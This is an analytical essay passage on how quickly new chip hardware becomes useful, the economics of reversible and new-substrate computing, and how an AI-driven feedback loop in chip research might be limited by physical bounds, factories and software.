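Even a new generation of the same kind of chip takes time to become useful. NVIDIA had announced the GB200 by 10 April 2024, when *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) discussed its likely performance. Sixteen months later, Patel and Nishball reported that nobody had completed a large training run on it. The software was immature, the copper connections between the GPUs kept failing, and the tools for diagnosing the failures weren't good enough. They thought the GB200 was taking only slightly longer to become useful than earlier generations had, and expected its software to improve considerably by the end of 2025.

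Part of the delay came from kernels, the heavily tuned routines that do most of a chip's work. Kernels written for the H100's generation didn't run on the GB200, so engineers had to write new ones from scratch. Ibarra and colleagues say Rubin can reuse most of the GB200's kernels, but Feynman, the next architecture, will need many new ones.

All this happened at the company with the most money and the most customers, on silicon chips that multiply matrices much as their predecessors did. A new substrate would also need new design tools and tests, and possibly new factories. A closer comparison is the history of extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on chips. Splitting Infinity recounts that the industry prototyped several competing techniques, and founded companies around them, before choosing this one. The industry has considered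 and rejected X-rays twice.

Delay reduces a new substrate's price advantage because conventional chips keep improving. At the recent rate of 49% a year, a prototype expected to make computation ten times cheaper than today's would lose its advantage in under six years. If it took ten years to reach the market, it would have to be 54 times cheaper than today's chips to match the conventional chips of that time, or 16 times cheaper at the slower rate in Cotra's forecast. Reversible circuits made from ordinary transistors have an advantage here because existing factories can produce them.

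Buyers also need a reason to take the risk. TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'* doubts that the roughly 30% energy saving of Vaire's test chip will persuade large cloud companies to invest. The cost model supports that doubt, because even cutting a whole data centre's electricity bill by 30% would reduce its annual cost by only about 2%.

### If AI speeds up chip research

All these delays are for research done by people. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could speed it up in a feedback loop, in which better AI designs better chips and better chips make AI more capable. They use "chip technology" to mean all the research and design work at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and the lithography machine maker ASML, as distinct from improving AI software or building more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will automate the software loop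 first and chip production last. Chip production also has the longest delays, because it requires new factories. Even if AI can't drive explosive progress by improving software alone, it might do so by improving chip technology as well, without more factories.

The distance to the physical limits determines how long such a loop could run. Davidson and colleagues estimate that hardware could improve by about two orders of magnitude with the present kind of chip, by six if it came near the Landauer limit, and possibly by more with reversible machines. They also estimate that better software could increase effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude. By these estimates, software and today's substrate together allow about 15 orders of magnitude, and a new substrate would raise the total to 19 or more.

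Energy efficiency has recently doubled about every 2.7 years. The third column below assumes that AI makes the whole process ten times as fast. The last column uses a sceptic's assumption that AI speeds up only research and design, which take one year of each doubling, and not factories, testing or software. The one-year figure is only an illustration, since there is no good measurement of the split.

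| Room for improvement | At the past rate | Everything 10 times faster | Only research and design 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 orders of magnitude | 18 years | 1.8 years | 12 years |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 54 years | 5.4 years | 36 years |

If only two orders of magnitude remain, a fast loop would end within a couple of years, and most further progress would have to come from software or making more chips. If six remain, chip technology could keep contributing for several more years. If reversible computers have no fixed limit, something else would have to stop the loop, such as slow devices or the price of materials.

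In the sceptical version, even infinitely fast research would make progress only about 1.6 times as fast. The larger improvements also require new substrates, which are the most likely to need new factories and software. This seems to be the strongest objection to a rapid loop in chip technology. It isn't decisive, because AI might make more progress with each round of manufacturing by simulating designs well enough to skip some generations, and robots might eventually build factories faster.

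Splitting Infinity raises a different objection, that finding the best arrangement of circuits on a chip is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This matters less than it sounds because engineers already use approximate solutions, and AI only has to find better ones. The post also cites stronger evidence, a reduction of just 6.2% in wire length on a Google TPU that AI helped to lay out. Each design may also allow such gains only once.

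Davidson and colleagues measure progress in chip technology by operations per joule, which is appropriate when energy limits how much computing people can do. At today's prices, the cost of hardware is a tighter limit than energy, so a 100-fold gain in energy efficiency would increase effective compute 100-fold only if chips also did 100 times as much work for the same money.

That could change within the period that long-range forecasts cover. Electricity now costs about a tenth as much as hardware. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year and energy efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, that ratio would rise by about 15% a year. Electricity would then cost as much as hardware in about 16 years, and running reversible chips at half speed would start to save money in about 21. If conventional chips kept getting cheaper at the same rate but stopped becoming more energy-efficient,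 reversible chips at half speed would start to save money in less than eight years.
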